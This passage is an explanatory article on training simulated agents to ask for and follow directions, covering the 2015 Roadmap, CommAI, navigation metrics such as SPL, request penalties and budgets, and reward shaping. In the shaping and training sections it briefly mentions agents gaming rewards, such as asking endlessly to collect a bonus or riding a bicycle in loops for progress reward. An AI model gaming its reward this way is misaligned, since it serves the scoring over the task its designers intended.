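# Agents that ask for directions: learning to request help and follow the answers in simulated search tasks

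## The search task and how agents are trained for it

In object search with help, a research task in artificial intelligence, a computer program called an agent has to find something in a building it does not know, and it may ask for directions on the way. The task might be to "find a mug" in a house. The agent has no map and no sensor that reports its position. It sees what is in front of it through a camera, and it can turn, walk to a neighbouring spot, stop, or ask for help. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) sets such searches in a simulator made from images of real homes. In its mug example, the agent starts in a bedroom and gets lost around the bathroom. It asks for help, and a simulated assistant replies with a written instruction and a picture of the place where the instruction ends. The agent follows the instruction, resumes its search, gets lost and asks again, and finally stops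 near a mug in the kitchen.

Without the option to ask for help, the search task is a standard one called ObjectNav. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as navigating to an object, known only by its label, in an unexplored environment. General knowledge helps to some extent, since mugs tend to be in kitchens and kitchens have a recognisable look, but an agent can't use it to work out which of four doors leads to a particular kitchen.

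An agent that asks well needs three skills:

- **Noticing that it needs help.** The agent has to tell a search that is merely slow from one that is going nowhere.
- **Asking.** In the simplest arrangement this is a bare signal, and whoever answers works out what to say from the agent's position. Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, a survey of agents that find their way by language, distinguish this from dialogue, in which the agent words its own question.
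- **Turning the reply into movements.** "Turn left at the carpet" is useless to an agent that cannot pick out the carpet.

When an agent can ask for help only by sending a signal with no further content, noticing that it is lost and asking for help are nearly the same decision. But the agent may correctly judge that it is lost and still not ask because it has only one request left. It may also have nobody to ask, as in *Help, Anna!*, where assistants respond only when the agent is close to them.

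Nguyen, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention*, distinguish two ways of helping an agent in trouble. A helper who intervenes directly overrides the agent's choices, as a driver does when taking the wheel of a self-driving car. A helper who intervenes indirectly, for example by telling the car to stop, only adds information to the agent's surroundings, which the agent can misread. Directions are indirect, so when a search fails after a request, the agent may have asked at the wrong time, or asked at the right time and misunderstood the answer.

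### Requester, guide and training teacher

Three parties deal with the agent in these experiments, and researchers' names for them overlap badly.

| Role | What it does | When it is present | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Sets the task ("find a mug"); need not know the way | At the start of each task | User, commander |
| Guide | Answers help requests while the agent is at work | In training and in testing | Advisor, assistant, oracle, Teacher |
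| Training teacher | Shows the right action | In training only | Teacher, expert |

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the roles of requester, "advisor" and "teacher" most clearly. The requester gives only the goal, such as finding a towel in the kitchen, because a person who wants something found may not know the way to it. The teacher is available only during training, while the advisor can still guide the agent afterward.

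The words "teacher" and "oracle" each have more than one meaning in this research. In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) proposed training a language-learning machine in a simulated world, where a single scripted program called the "Teacher" sets the tasks, gives rewards and answers the machine's requests. This Teacher is both requester and guide, and it remains available to the machine as a source of information. A reader who applies that meaning to the later experiments will think the agent had help during its tests that it did not have. Gu and colleagues use "oracle" for the guide, but in the names of some scoring rules it means an imaginary perfect decision-maker.

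The guide and the training teacher can use the same calculation. When the agent of Nguyen and colleagues asks for help, the guide takes the next few best moves from the navigation teacher, which has access to the whole map, and puts them into words, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". The training teacher uses the same moves to correct the agent's decision rule. The guide gives the agent only the sentence, which the agent still has to interpret.

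### What the agent sees and what it decides

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from the information it has. In most of this work, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. Agents that can ask for help usually have two policies, a navigation policy that chooses the next movement and a help policy that decides whether to ask. Nguyen and Daumé build these as separate networks and feed the navigation network's output into the help network, so that probability spread evenly over many directions can serve as a sign that the agent is lost.

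What the agent receives at each step is an observation, here mainly a camera image. The true state of the world includes the floor plan, the agent's own position and the place of every mug. When observations reveal only part of that state, the task is partially observable. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. A picture of a door might come from many different places, and each place might call for a different move. The current image is then not enough to act on, and the agent has to carry a memory forward. In Murphy's notation it updates an internal state $z$ from its last action $a$ and its new observation $o$,

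$$z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),$$

where $SU$ is the state-update function, and the policy acts on $z$ instead of on the image alone. In principle one can calculate the best policy for such a problem if one knows exactly how the world works and how observations arise from it. In practice Murphy calls the calculation "wildly intractable", which is why researchers train approximate policies instead.

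Partial observability also makes directions valuable. An agent in a corridor may not know which room contains its target, and one sentence from somebody who knows the house can save it a long walk through the wrong rooms.

### Learning from reward and learning from shown actions

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. The agent tries actions, a reward function returns a number after each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the expected total goes up. In the plainest version of a search task the reward is 1 on reaching the object and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that the total counted from step $t$ is

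$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In an example from Murphy, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. The discount therefore favours short searches without anyone having to program a route.

If nothing limited requests, the reward would equally favour asking at every step. Two common ways to limit them are to subtract a penalty from the reward for each request or to set a budget, a fixed maximum per task. For example, with a reward of 1 for finding the mug and a penalty of 0.1 per request, an agent that finds it after three requests earns 0.7, ignoring the discount. Nguyen and colleagues chose a budget. They reasoned that more requests can only help the agent succeed, so the people who use it should decide how much help a success is worth. A penalty lets the agent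 ask often in a hard house and never in an easy one, while a budget guarantees that the guide never gets more than a set number of requests per task.

Imitation learning does without reward. A training teacher shows the right action in each situation, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to match. The general aim, as Nguyen and Daumé describe it, is to find the policy $\pi$ for which this average is smallest:

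$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\big[L(\pi(s), \pi_T(s))\big]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that an agent following $\pi$ visits, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far apart the two policies are in state $s$. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the teacher's action, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The subscript on the expectation means that the average runs over the states the agent itself reaches, including dead ends. In behaviour cloning, a simpler method, the teacher chooses the actions during training, so the agent practises only on the teacher's route and then has to cope with its own mistakes in the test.

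A teacher for movement is easy to build, because a program with the full map can compute the shortest path and give the next step. A teacher for asking is harder, because the right moment to ask depends on what the particular agent would do without help. Nguyen and colleagues say that calculating this exactly takes too much computation, so they write rules of thumb instead. One rule marks a request as right when the agent has strayed too far from the shortest path. They prefer copying a teacher with full information to learning from reward because, they argue, it takes fewer trials and produces less erratic behaviour, while a policy trained on reward may exploit the scoring in unintended ways.

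The training method affects what we can infer when an agent asks for help unprompted, as both kinds do in the test. The imitator has seen thousands of examples of when to ask, labeled using someone else's rules of thumb, so it learns poor timing if those rules are poor. An agent trained on reward has seen no such examples and asks because asking has led to higher reward. If the penalty for asking is badly set, it learns to ask too often or not at all.

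### Scoring a search

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of test tasks in which the agent ends at the object. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended requiring an agent to signal that it is done and counting the task as a failure if it doesn't, because an agent that walks past a mug without registering it has not found it. A more lenient measure, the oracle success rate, counts a search as successful if the agent came close enough to the object at any point. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a wide gap between the two rates suggests trouble in learning when to stop.

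Papers differ widely on how close an agent must get to its target to succeed. Anderson and colleagues suggested twice the width of the agent's body, which came to 0.4 metres in several of their standard set-ups. Batra and colleagues proposed 1 metre from the object's surface, provided the object can be seen from the stopping point. The 2026 survey gives 3 metres as typical for agents that follow language instructions. Success rates from papers with different thresholds can't be fairly ranked together.

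Success rate also treats a direct walk and an hour of wandering alike. To correct for that, Anderson and colleagues introduced SPL, success weighted by path length:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N}, \qquad c_i = S_i \cdot \ell_i / \max(\ell_i, p_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $c_i$ is what task $i$ contributes, $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded at task $i$ and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. Take four invented mug hunts in which the shortest path to the mug is 10 metres. The agent finds the mug after travelling 10, 20 and 40 metres in the first three hunts, and fails in the fourth. The tasks contribute 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so SPL is 1.75 divided by 4, or about 0.44, while the success rate is 0.75. SPL remains in use. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of agents in the video game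 Minecraft, applies it to 180 tasks.

SPL has known weaknesses. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. Batra and colleagues point out that an agent that gives up just outside the success radius scores zero, the same as one that never moved. They also warn against comparing SPL across datasets, because a small detour lowers the score less on a long route than on a short one.

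For agents that ask for help, another gap in SPL matters more. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that SPL does not penalize actions that don't lengthen the path, such as pausing. A help request is also such an action, so an agent that asked at every step and followed each answer perfectly would score 1 without finding any of the route itself. SPL therefore means little for these agents unless it is reported with the number of requests per task.

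Nguyen and colleagues train agents in 61 buildings and hold back 29. Their "seen" tests set new tasks in the training buildings, and their "unseen" tests use buildings from the held-back group. In a seen building, an agent may simply remember where the kitchen is. It can't do that in an unseen building, which is also where a person would want directions. In earlier navigation research, some agents trained for days or weeks in the same place where they were tested, and Anderson and colleagues asked researchers to measure and report all such prior exposure.

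### Why the house and the guide are programs

Training takes far more trials than people would sit through. The agents in *Offline Visual Representation Learning for Embodied Navigation* (2022), which searched simulated homes for objects without asking for help, each trained for about 475 million steps. At one step per second without a break, that would take about fifteen years. The training set of Nguyen and colleagues has 94,798 tasks, and a person who answered one request for help in each, at half a minute per answer, would need about 790 hours. Both times are rough estimates, not figures from the papers.

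Simulators also give every research group the same houses, which makes results repeatable, and they contain the full map, which a teacher needs during training to work out the right move. Anderson and colleagues recommended simulators for their repeatability but also recalled an old robotics gibe that simulations are "doomed to succeed".

A scripted guide can answer any number of questions, and by default its answers are correct. Nguyen and colleagues give their guide perfect knowledge of the building, the task and the agent. They describe this as a simplification, since a helper only has to know more than the agent that is lost. The assistants in *Help, Anna!* know only certain routes, and their directions may take the agent only part of the way.

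## The 2015 proposal for a learner that asks its teacher the way

Mikolov and colleagues wanted a machine that people could teach by talking to it, and asking for directions is one of many lessons in their *Roadmap*. They compared the simulated world of the early lessons to a kindergarten. A program called the Learner would learn a little language there, as well as a more general ability to build new skills from old ones, and would later work with human users and the internet. They expected it to still ask questions then. In one of their examples, a user wants to know where to start with reinforcement learning, and the machine can ask her whether she prefers videos or articles and how much mathematics it should assume.

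### A world made of text

The Learner moves about a grid of cells that contains barriers, such as walls and water, and objects, such as pears and mugs. It acts by typing commands such as "I move" or "I look", and it receives a line of text rather than an image in return. It can observe only the cell it occupies and the one it faces.

The Learner interacts with two scripted programs. The Teacher both makes requests and gives guidance, and the Environment executes the Learner's commands and reports the outcome, for example "you moved". The Teacher writes simple English that becomes vaguer as the course proceeds, but the Environment accepts only exact commands. It does nothing if the Learner writes "I turn" instead of "I turn left". The Learner therefore spends much of its training learning to translate the Teacher's English into exact commands.

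The Learner receives all its input as a stream of bits on one channel and sends all its output on another. Messages from the Teacher start with the letter T, and those from the Environment start with E. The Learner must start its own messages with an at sign and the recipient's letter, or they have no effect.

Reward is either 1 or -1. Mikolov and colleagues limited it to two values so that human users, who take over control of reward from the Teacher, would not have to decide how much to give. Negative reward steers the Learner away from dead ends and damaging behaviour. For each task, the Teacher stores a small set of expected responses and rewards only an exact match.

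### The lessons before asking

The course resembles a computer game in which later levels require skills from earlier ones. The Teacher first rewards the Learner for repeating single characters, then words and control strings. The Learner needs this practice because it cannot rely on luck to produce its first question. A program that typed letters and spaces at random would produce "how to find an apple" less than once in $10^{28}$ attempts (a rough calculation, not a figure from the paper).

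Next the Learner learns to issue commands. The Teacher tells it to send "I move" to the Environment. In the example dialogue, the Learner sends gibberish first to nobody, then to the Teacher, then to the Environment. It eventually gets the command through with extra words, and with practice it leaves them out. At this stage it doesn't have to understand what the command does.

After that, the Learner's reward depends on the effects of its commands. If the Teacher orders it to move, turn right and move again, and a barrier blocks the last step, the Learner gets no reward, even though it typed the correct commands.

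A later task, "pick an object", already involves a small version of the choice between searching and asking. The Environment has no word for objects in general, so the Learner tries the objects it can name one by one, first the apple, then the pear, until one works. Once the Teacher has taught it the command "I look", it can find out what is in front of it and name the right object at once. It still has to try names one by one in places too dark to see.

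The Teacher then names whole sequences of actions. To teach "find an apple", it tells the Learner to move and look. The Learner sees grass. The Teacher repeats the order, the Learner sees an apple and receives its reward, and the Teacher says that this is called "find an apple". From one example, the Learner could conclude that the phrase means moving and looking exactly twice. Mikolov and colleagues therefore call for many examples of different lengths, until the only interpretation that fits is a loop of moving and looking that ends when an apple comes into view.

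The loop works on open ground when an apple is straight ahead. A Learner that only goes forward will stop at the first wall. It then has to invent a search that includes turning, or learn one from more examples.

### Asking how to find an apple

Mikolov and colleagues introduce asking at this point because finding an apple without directions "might involve a long random search". In the first lesson, the Teacher dictates the question by sending "ask me how to find an apple". The Learner mistakenly copies the whole sentence, including the instruction "ask me", and sends it to the Environment instead of the Teacher. It then sends "how to find an apple" to the Teacher and gets an answer telling it to turn right, move, move again and pick the apple.

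The Learner splits this sentence into four commands and sends them one at a time, because the Environment does not parse commands joined by "and", as an earlier lesson showed. The Environment confirms each of the first three. After the fourth, the Learner has the apple and the Teacher gives a reward of 1.

The Learner is rewarded only if it both asks correctly and follows the answer, so one that asks correctly but then goes the wrong way gets no more than one that never asks. This usefully ties asking to using the answer, but it also makes the task harder to learn, because a missing reward doesn't show whether the Learner failed at asking or at following. The order of the course is meant to help, since a Learner that has passed the earlier levels should already be able to carry out a series of commands.

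Up to this point, the Teacher has told the Learner when to ask for directions and what words to use. In the next stage, which Mikolov and colleagues describe in a single sentence with no dialogue, the Teacher mixes these dictated trials with others in which it sets a task without telling the Learner to ask. The Learner could in principle complete these tasks by random search, but it gets its reward considerably sooner if it asks for directions on its own initiative and follows them.

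This stage gives the Learner little practice in noticing when it needs help. The Teacher is always available and gives precise directions, so the Learner has little reason to wait until it is lost in an unfamiliar search. It can ask first and search only if it gets no answer.

### The two incentives and what they leave out

Mikolov and colleagues propose two reasons for the Learner to ask. The first is a bonus reward that the Teacher gives in the early stages whenever the Learner addresses it spontaneously. Without this bonus, the Learner might never ask an unprompted question and so never discover that asking questions is useful. The bonus can also lead the Learner to talk only to collect it, and the word "initially" in their description suggests that they meant to withdraw it.

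The second incentive is permanent. The Learner's objective is to maximise its average reward over time. Two solutions to a task may both bring a reward of 1, but the quicker one leaves more time to earn further rewards. In the apple exchange, the successful question and the four commands take five messages. If a blind search took fifty (an invented figure), a Learner that asked could collect ten apples in the time another took to find one. Mikolov and colleagues also suggest measuring time by the clock instead of in simulation steps, which would penalise a Learner that computes for a long time before each move.

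Neither incentive accounts for the Teacher's effort. A request takes only the time the Learner needs to send it and read the reply, so a Learner that had fully learned this objective would ask at the start of any task where the directions saved it even one move. This does no harm while a script supplies the answers, but the plan is for people to eventually take the Teacher's place. They could discourage requests only by the general means of giving negative reward or telling the machine not to do something again. Later researchers had to add penalties and request limits to get agents that asked sparingly.

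The form of the questions is also narrow, because the Teacher can respond only to a fixed list of expressions. "How to find an apple" works because somebody wrote a reply to it, while "where is the apple" would fail unless it were also on the list. The Learner therefore acquires something closer to a fixed phrase with a blank in it than to the ability to word a question. Mikolov and colleagues accept that the Learner will come out of the simulation with a very impoverished version of natural language, and they count on its learning ability to make up the rest once it meets human users. They also set aside periods with no assigned task, in which it can explore and talk to the Teacher freely. In principle it could try out questions then, though only the listed ones would get a reply.

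The paper describes a design and contains no trained agent. Mikolov and colleagues wrote both sides of every dialogue. They use three dots to mark omitted messages, such as those of a Learner trying several solutions before it finds the right one, so most of the learning would have to happen in the parts they left out. They say they have no concrete proposal for how to build the Learner. They think it would need a long-term memory that stores skills as well as facts, and they argue that the methods of the time could not provide one. We can work out from the paper which behaviour the scheme would reward, but it gives no evidence that any learning program would arrive at that behaviour, or of how much practice it would need.

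### What researchers built from the plan

Facebook's researchers turned part of the plan into software. InfoQ's *CommAI, a Training and Testing AI System by Facebook* (2016) covered the announcement of CommAI-env, a platform on which a learning program exchanges bits with an environment that sets tasks and gives rewards. The documentation of *CommAI-env* gives as examples counting, memorising lists and answering questions about them, and following navigation instructions in a world of text. It mentions no task in which the learner has to request the instructions. People can also take the learner's place, and a scrambled mode replaces every word with a made-up one so that knowing English doesn't help them. The sample learners named in the documentation are simple programs, including one for repeating and one for memorising. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the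 official code dates from June 2016, last changed in September 2020 and is now archived.

In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) restated the aims behind the platform and described a set of starter tasks called CommAI-mini, which have no grid or apples. The environment describes a family of letter strings and then asks the learner either to judge a string or to produce one. Given the description "C or D" and the string "CCCC", the learner should answer "true". If it misjudges a string, the environment gives it the right answer, and if it produces a wrong string, the environment shows it a correct one. The learner therefore gets help after every mistake without asking, and it speaks only when it is its turn to answer. Baroni and colleagues trained no agent on these tasks either. They conjectured that the machine-learning methods of early 2017 could not solve the tasks without astronomical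 numbers of examples.

The *Roadmap* had called for a public competition, and GoodAI, a company in Prague, ran the first round of its General AI Challenge from February to August 2017. The tasks were based on CommAI-mini, with simpler ones leading up to them. The goal was gradual learning, which means using old skills to learn new ones faster. Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, counted over 500 registered participants from 56 countries, but only 13 submissions. Eight of these included a working agent, according to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, and none finished the secret set of test tasks. The best completed almost a quarter of them. Some agents used all 24 hours of their computing time on the first task. The jury, which included Mikolov, named no winner and split $7,000 among four finalists.

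Those results don't show whether a program can learn to ask, because the competition gave its agents nobody to ask. The organisers, Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), wrote in *General AI Challenge Round One* that the agent "has no way of communicating its needs", such as a wish to return to an earlier task or move on to another example. They made up for this with time limits. An agent that overran the first limit on an example could no longer succeed at it but could go on exploring, and at the second limit the environment moved it along. They listed the inability to call up previous tasks among the round's difficulties.

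GoodAI announced a further round on gradual learning for 2018. The second round described in its *Round results* was instead about the risks of a race between AI developers, and the entries were essays and policy proposals. Neither the platform's documentation nor the two 2017 papers report a system that learned to ask for directions as in the apple lesson.

### The case for a toy world, and objections

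Mikolov and colleagues knew that using a simulated world went against received opinion. Researchers in the 1970s had built programs that conversed about simulated worlds of blocks, and the programs failed to carry over to real settings. Mikolov and colleagues blame this on programmers having written in all the knowledge by hand, so that each step toward the real world meant writing more of it. They argue that a program that had learned how to learn would avoid this problem. They also had practical reasons for choosing a small world, where experimenters can relate the tasks to one another and make sure that each has a solution. Starting from video would have required heavy computing, slowed the training of even simple models and made success harder to define.

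The sharpest objection to the *Roadmap* is that it passes all perception and action through language. *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (2016) makes this criticism and argues for agents that sense and act in a world that is "not only linguistic". In general, an agent cannot find out everything about its surroundings by sending text queries, even to an interlocutor that knows everything.

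This matters particularly for the apple lesson. The Learner sees only one cell ahead and uses a command for each look, while a camera takes in most of a room at once. Directions help a searcher more when it can see less, so the grid may exaggerate how much an agent gains by asking.

Mikolov and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They granted that a machine trained on language might miss skills that people gain by watching the world, and suggested adding tasks in which images arrive as bits over the same channel. *Virtual Embodiment* (Kiela, Bulat and colleagues, 2016), whose first author also worked at Facebook's laboratory, instead proposed giving agents virtual bodies as a long-term strategy for AI research.

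Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) were more favourable in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, a review of proposed routes to human-level AI. They called the *Roadmap* the only proposal that described the training of such a system from end to end, but objected that it offered nothing concrete for the hardest parts, including long-term memory and the ability to combine skills. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to asking for help, because the Learner has to recognise that a question it once repeated on command can also help in a task where nobody has mentioned it.

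Mikolov and colleagues warned that a synthetic world could lead them to overrate arbitrary features and neglect those more common in natural settings. A Teacher that is always present, never busy and ready with exact directions may well be one of those arbitrary features. They thought it might be important to bring in real people fairly soon, but left the exact timing open.

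## Theory: when asking is worth its cost

Whether asking for directions is worthwhile depends on how long the search would take without them. The following grid and its figures are a worked example and come from none of the papers. The agent starts in one corner of a ten-by-ten grid with no walls, and an apple is equally likely to be in any of the other 99 cells. The agent moves one cell per step, turns without using a step, and notices the apple only when it reaches the apple's cell. Finding the apple earns a reward of 1, after which the agent goes back to the corner and a new apple appears in a random cell.

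### Searching and asking on a 10-by-10 grid

Without help, the agent can do no better than sweep the grid row by row. Each move brings it to a new cell, so it is equally likely to find the apple after any number of moves from 1 to 99, and the average is 50. No blind search can be faster on average, because no move can check more than one new cell. A random walk, in which the agent picks directions by chance and wastes a step whenever it bumps into the edge, takes about 270 steps because the agent keeps returning to cells it has already checked.

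An agent that knows where the apple is can walk straight there, which takes 9.1 moves on average. If the question and the answer take one step each, asking brings the total to 11.1 steps.

| Strategy | Average steps per apple | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | about 270 | 0.004 |
| Row-by-row sweep | 50 | 0.020 |
| Ask, then walk straight there | 11.1 | 0.090 |

Now suppose that each request subtracts $c$ from the agent's reward. An agent that asks once per apple earns $(1-c)/11.1$ per step, while one that sweeps earns $1/50$. Asking is better when $1-c$ is more than $11.1/50$, which means when $c$ is below about 0.78.

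The same figure follows from a rule that also works away from the grid. Asking saves 38.9 steps, and a step is worth 0.020 to an agent that could spend it sweeping for the next apple. The product is 0.78. In general, an agent should ask when

$$(p_{\text{ask}} - p_{\text{search}})\,R + \rho\,(T_{\text{search}} - T_{\text{ask}}) > c.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of finding the object, $R$ is the reward for finding it, $T$ is the expected number of steps, and $\rho$ is the reward the agent can earn per step. The first term is the gain in success and the second is the value of the time saved. On the grid both strategies always succeed, so only the second term counts.

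The largest penalty an agent should accept for asking depends on what it is trying to maximise. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a single apple to find, the sweep has a value of 0.63 and asking has a value of 0.90 before the penalty, so the agent should ask only if the penalty is below about 0.26. If only success counts and there is no time limit, asking adds nothing, because the sweep always finds the apple eventually. With a limit of 30 steps, the sweep finds the apple in only 30% of tasks while asking still always succeeds, so the agent should accept a penalty of up to 0.70. Changing the time limit or the discount therefore changes how often the agent should ask, even if the penalty stays the same.

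A request is also worth less as the search goes on. After five rows without an apple, 50 cells remain. Sweeping them takes 25.5 more moves on average, while asking takes 9.5 steps, so asking saves 16 steps, worth 0.32. In the last row it saves nothing, because the sweep is already heading straight for the apple. If a request carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent should ask at the start or not at all. Asking only as a last resort, as many people do, is a mistake on this grid. Looking around first makes sense when it takes few steps and may find the target, for example when the mug is often in the first room.

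### No price, a price or a budget

If asking carries no penalty, as in the 2015 *Roadmap*, the agent should ask for help with every apple. If there is a penalty, the agent should ask only when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* with a program that answered questions about films. Before answering, the program could ask a simulated teacher one question. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned -1, and the researchers tried penalties from 0 to 2 for asking. Since a right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, asking increases the expected reward when it raises the chance of being right by more than half the penalty.

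The trained programs behaved broadly as this rule predicts. Programs that lacked the information they needed always asked when the penalty for asking was small, and asked less as it grew. Well-informed programs stopped asking at lower penalties because they had less to gain. As the less-informed programs asked less, they also gave fewer right answers.

An agent trained by imitation has no reward from which to subtract a price, but researchers can add the price to its loss. Kolb, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication*, trained an agent in a grid world with the loss

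$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda g,$$

where $L_{\text{ce}}$ measures how far the agent's choice is from the training teacher's action, $g$ is 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ is the price. In their simpler task $\lambda$ was 0.3. If the guide's message made the right action certain, asking would then pay whenever the agent alone gave that action a probability below about 0.74 (a calculation from the formula, not a figure from the paper).

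A budget puts an implied price on each request, equal to what the agent would have gained from the best alternative use of that request. For example, suppose an agent alternates between the 10-by-10 grid and a 4-by-4 grid and may ask once for every two apples. A request saves 38.9 steps on the large grid and only 2.8 on the small one, so the agent should ask every time it is on the large grid. It would behave the same way if requests were unlimited but each had a price between about 0.26 and 1.34. The upper figure can exceed the reward for an apple because time saved on the large grid lets the agent collect more apples on the small one.

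The implied price of a request is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, which is the extra reward that one more permitted request would bring. It rises when requests are scarce and falls to zero when the agent has more requests than it can use. It also rises if the agent moves to harder buildings under the same budget, because each answer then saves more. If each task has a strict limit, such as the one Nguyen and colleagues set in photographed homes, unused requests are worthless once the task ends, so near the end the agent should use them even for small gains.

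### A bonus for asking, and why it has to end

The *Roadmap* proposed a bonus to get its Learner to start asking. Suppose every question on the grid earns a bonus $b$. An agent that keeps asking and never fetches the apple earns $b/2$ per step, since each exchange takes two steps. One that asks once and then fetches the apple earns $(1+b)/11.1$ per step. Endless asking earns more once $b$ exceeds $2/9.1$, or about 0.22. Above that level, the agent brings fewer apples as it learns to earn more reward.

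A smaller bonus can still harm training. With $b$ at 0.1, endless asking earns 0.05 per step, more than the sweep and over ten times as much as a random walk. The best policy is still to ask once and fetch the apple, which earns 0.099 per step, but an agent that can't yet follow directions can't carry it out. It may settle into asking for the bonus and get little practice at following the answers. The bonus should therefore start large enough to get the agent to ask, then shrink to zero as the agent learns to use the replies.

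There is also a way to design a bonus that never needs to end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. When these payments are added up along a path, the potentials of all the states in between cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the resulting total for a path of $T$ steps,

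$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $G$ is the original return and $G'$ is the return with shaping. The agent has no control over the starting state $s_0$, and with discounting the end term vanishes on a long enough path, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

On the grid, a designer could set the potential at 0.5 while the agent holds directions to an apple it has not yet reached, and at 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the first question then earns 0.5. A second question earns nothing, because the agent already holds directions. The agent loses the 0.5 when it reaches the apple, so the bonus only gives it part of the apple's reward early. The designer must also take the 0.5 back when a task runs out of time, or an agent could gain reward by asking and then standing still. Ng and colleagues also showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal, which could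 reward an agent for following directions as well as for getting them.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. A flat bonus of 0.1 is safe for a fully trained agent on this grid, but it would not be safe on a larger grid, where apples take longer to fetch. The best-known failures of this kind involve rewards that an agent can collect by going in circles. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in a loop.

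It is harder to attach a potential to the act of asking than to the state of having an answer. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential on actions shifts the agent's learned value estimates by an amount that differs between actions, and the agent has to correct for this shift before it chooses. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a method for converting any extra reward into potential-based form was found to be able to change the best policy. The researchers who showed this proposed reducing the extra reward to zero during training, as the fading bonus does. How fast to reduce it remains a practical problem. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the relation between the speed of such changes and the stability of the learner as unresolved.

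### Why uncertainty is a poor trigger

Designers often use a simpler rule and have the agent ask when it is unsure what to do, although uncertainty is a poor measure of an answer's value. According to Kolb and colleagues, Clouse's 1997 "ask for help" scheme worked this way, basing requests on how unsure the agent was about which action was best.

Suppose the agent knows the apple is five rows up and five columns to the right. Going up first is as good as going right first, so a sensible policy gives each a probability of one half. Directions would save the agent no steps, even though the usual measures rate it as maximally uncertain between the two moves. A reply is also useless if the guide doesn't know the answer or the agent can't understand the reply. Li and colleagues made a similar point about a question so hard that clarification is unlikely to help.

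The value of information captures what matters here. If $Q(a)$ is the expected total reward after action $a$, and $m$ is the guide's reply, a reply is worth

$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[\max_a Q(a \mid m)\big] - \max_a Q(a).$$

The first part is the agent's expected reward if it chooses an action after hearing the reply, and the second is its expected reward if it chooses now. The difference is zero when the same action is best whatever the reply, even if the agent is very unsure about everything else.

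This formula does not solve the opposite problem, an agent that is confident and wrong. Suppose the apples always lay in the bottom row in training but can lie anywhere in the test. The agent goes along the bottom row with complete confidence. Its mistaken beliefs also lead it to calculate that a reply would be worth nothing. Only experience of failure, or some sign that the situation is new, could lead it to ask.

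Training with a penalty for each question partly avoids this difficulty, because the agent learns from actual results where asking helped. Kolb and colleagues compared their agent's loss in each situation with the loss it would have had if forced to do the opposite, asking instead of not asking or the reverse. The agent tended to ask where the guide's message reduced its loss most, although they had not told it to ask when uncertain. It was also highly uncertain in these situations, so uncertainty and the benefit of asking often go together in practice. But an agent can learn where asking helps only for the kinds of mistake it makes during training.

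### Guarantees for agents that can ask

In the cases so far, a wrong move has only wasted time. Some mistakes can't be undone, so a theory of when to ask must account for more than the number of steps. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and cannot get it back. The paper's agent learns to avoid such states and asks for help if it enters one. The theoretical work described next aims for agents that ask before making the mistake.

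The central measure is regret, the difference between the expected reward of a reference policy and that of the agent. The reference may be the best possible policy or the helper's. On the grid, an agent that sweeps for 1,000 steps finds about 20 apples while one that asks finds about 90, so the sweeping agent's regret against the asking policy is about 70. If it never changes its policy, its regret grows in proportion to time. Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than that, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

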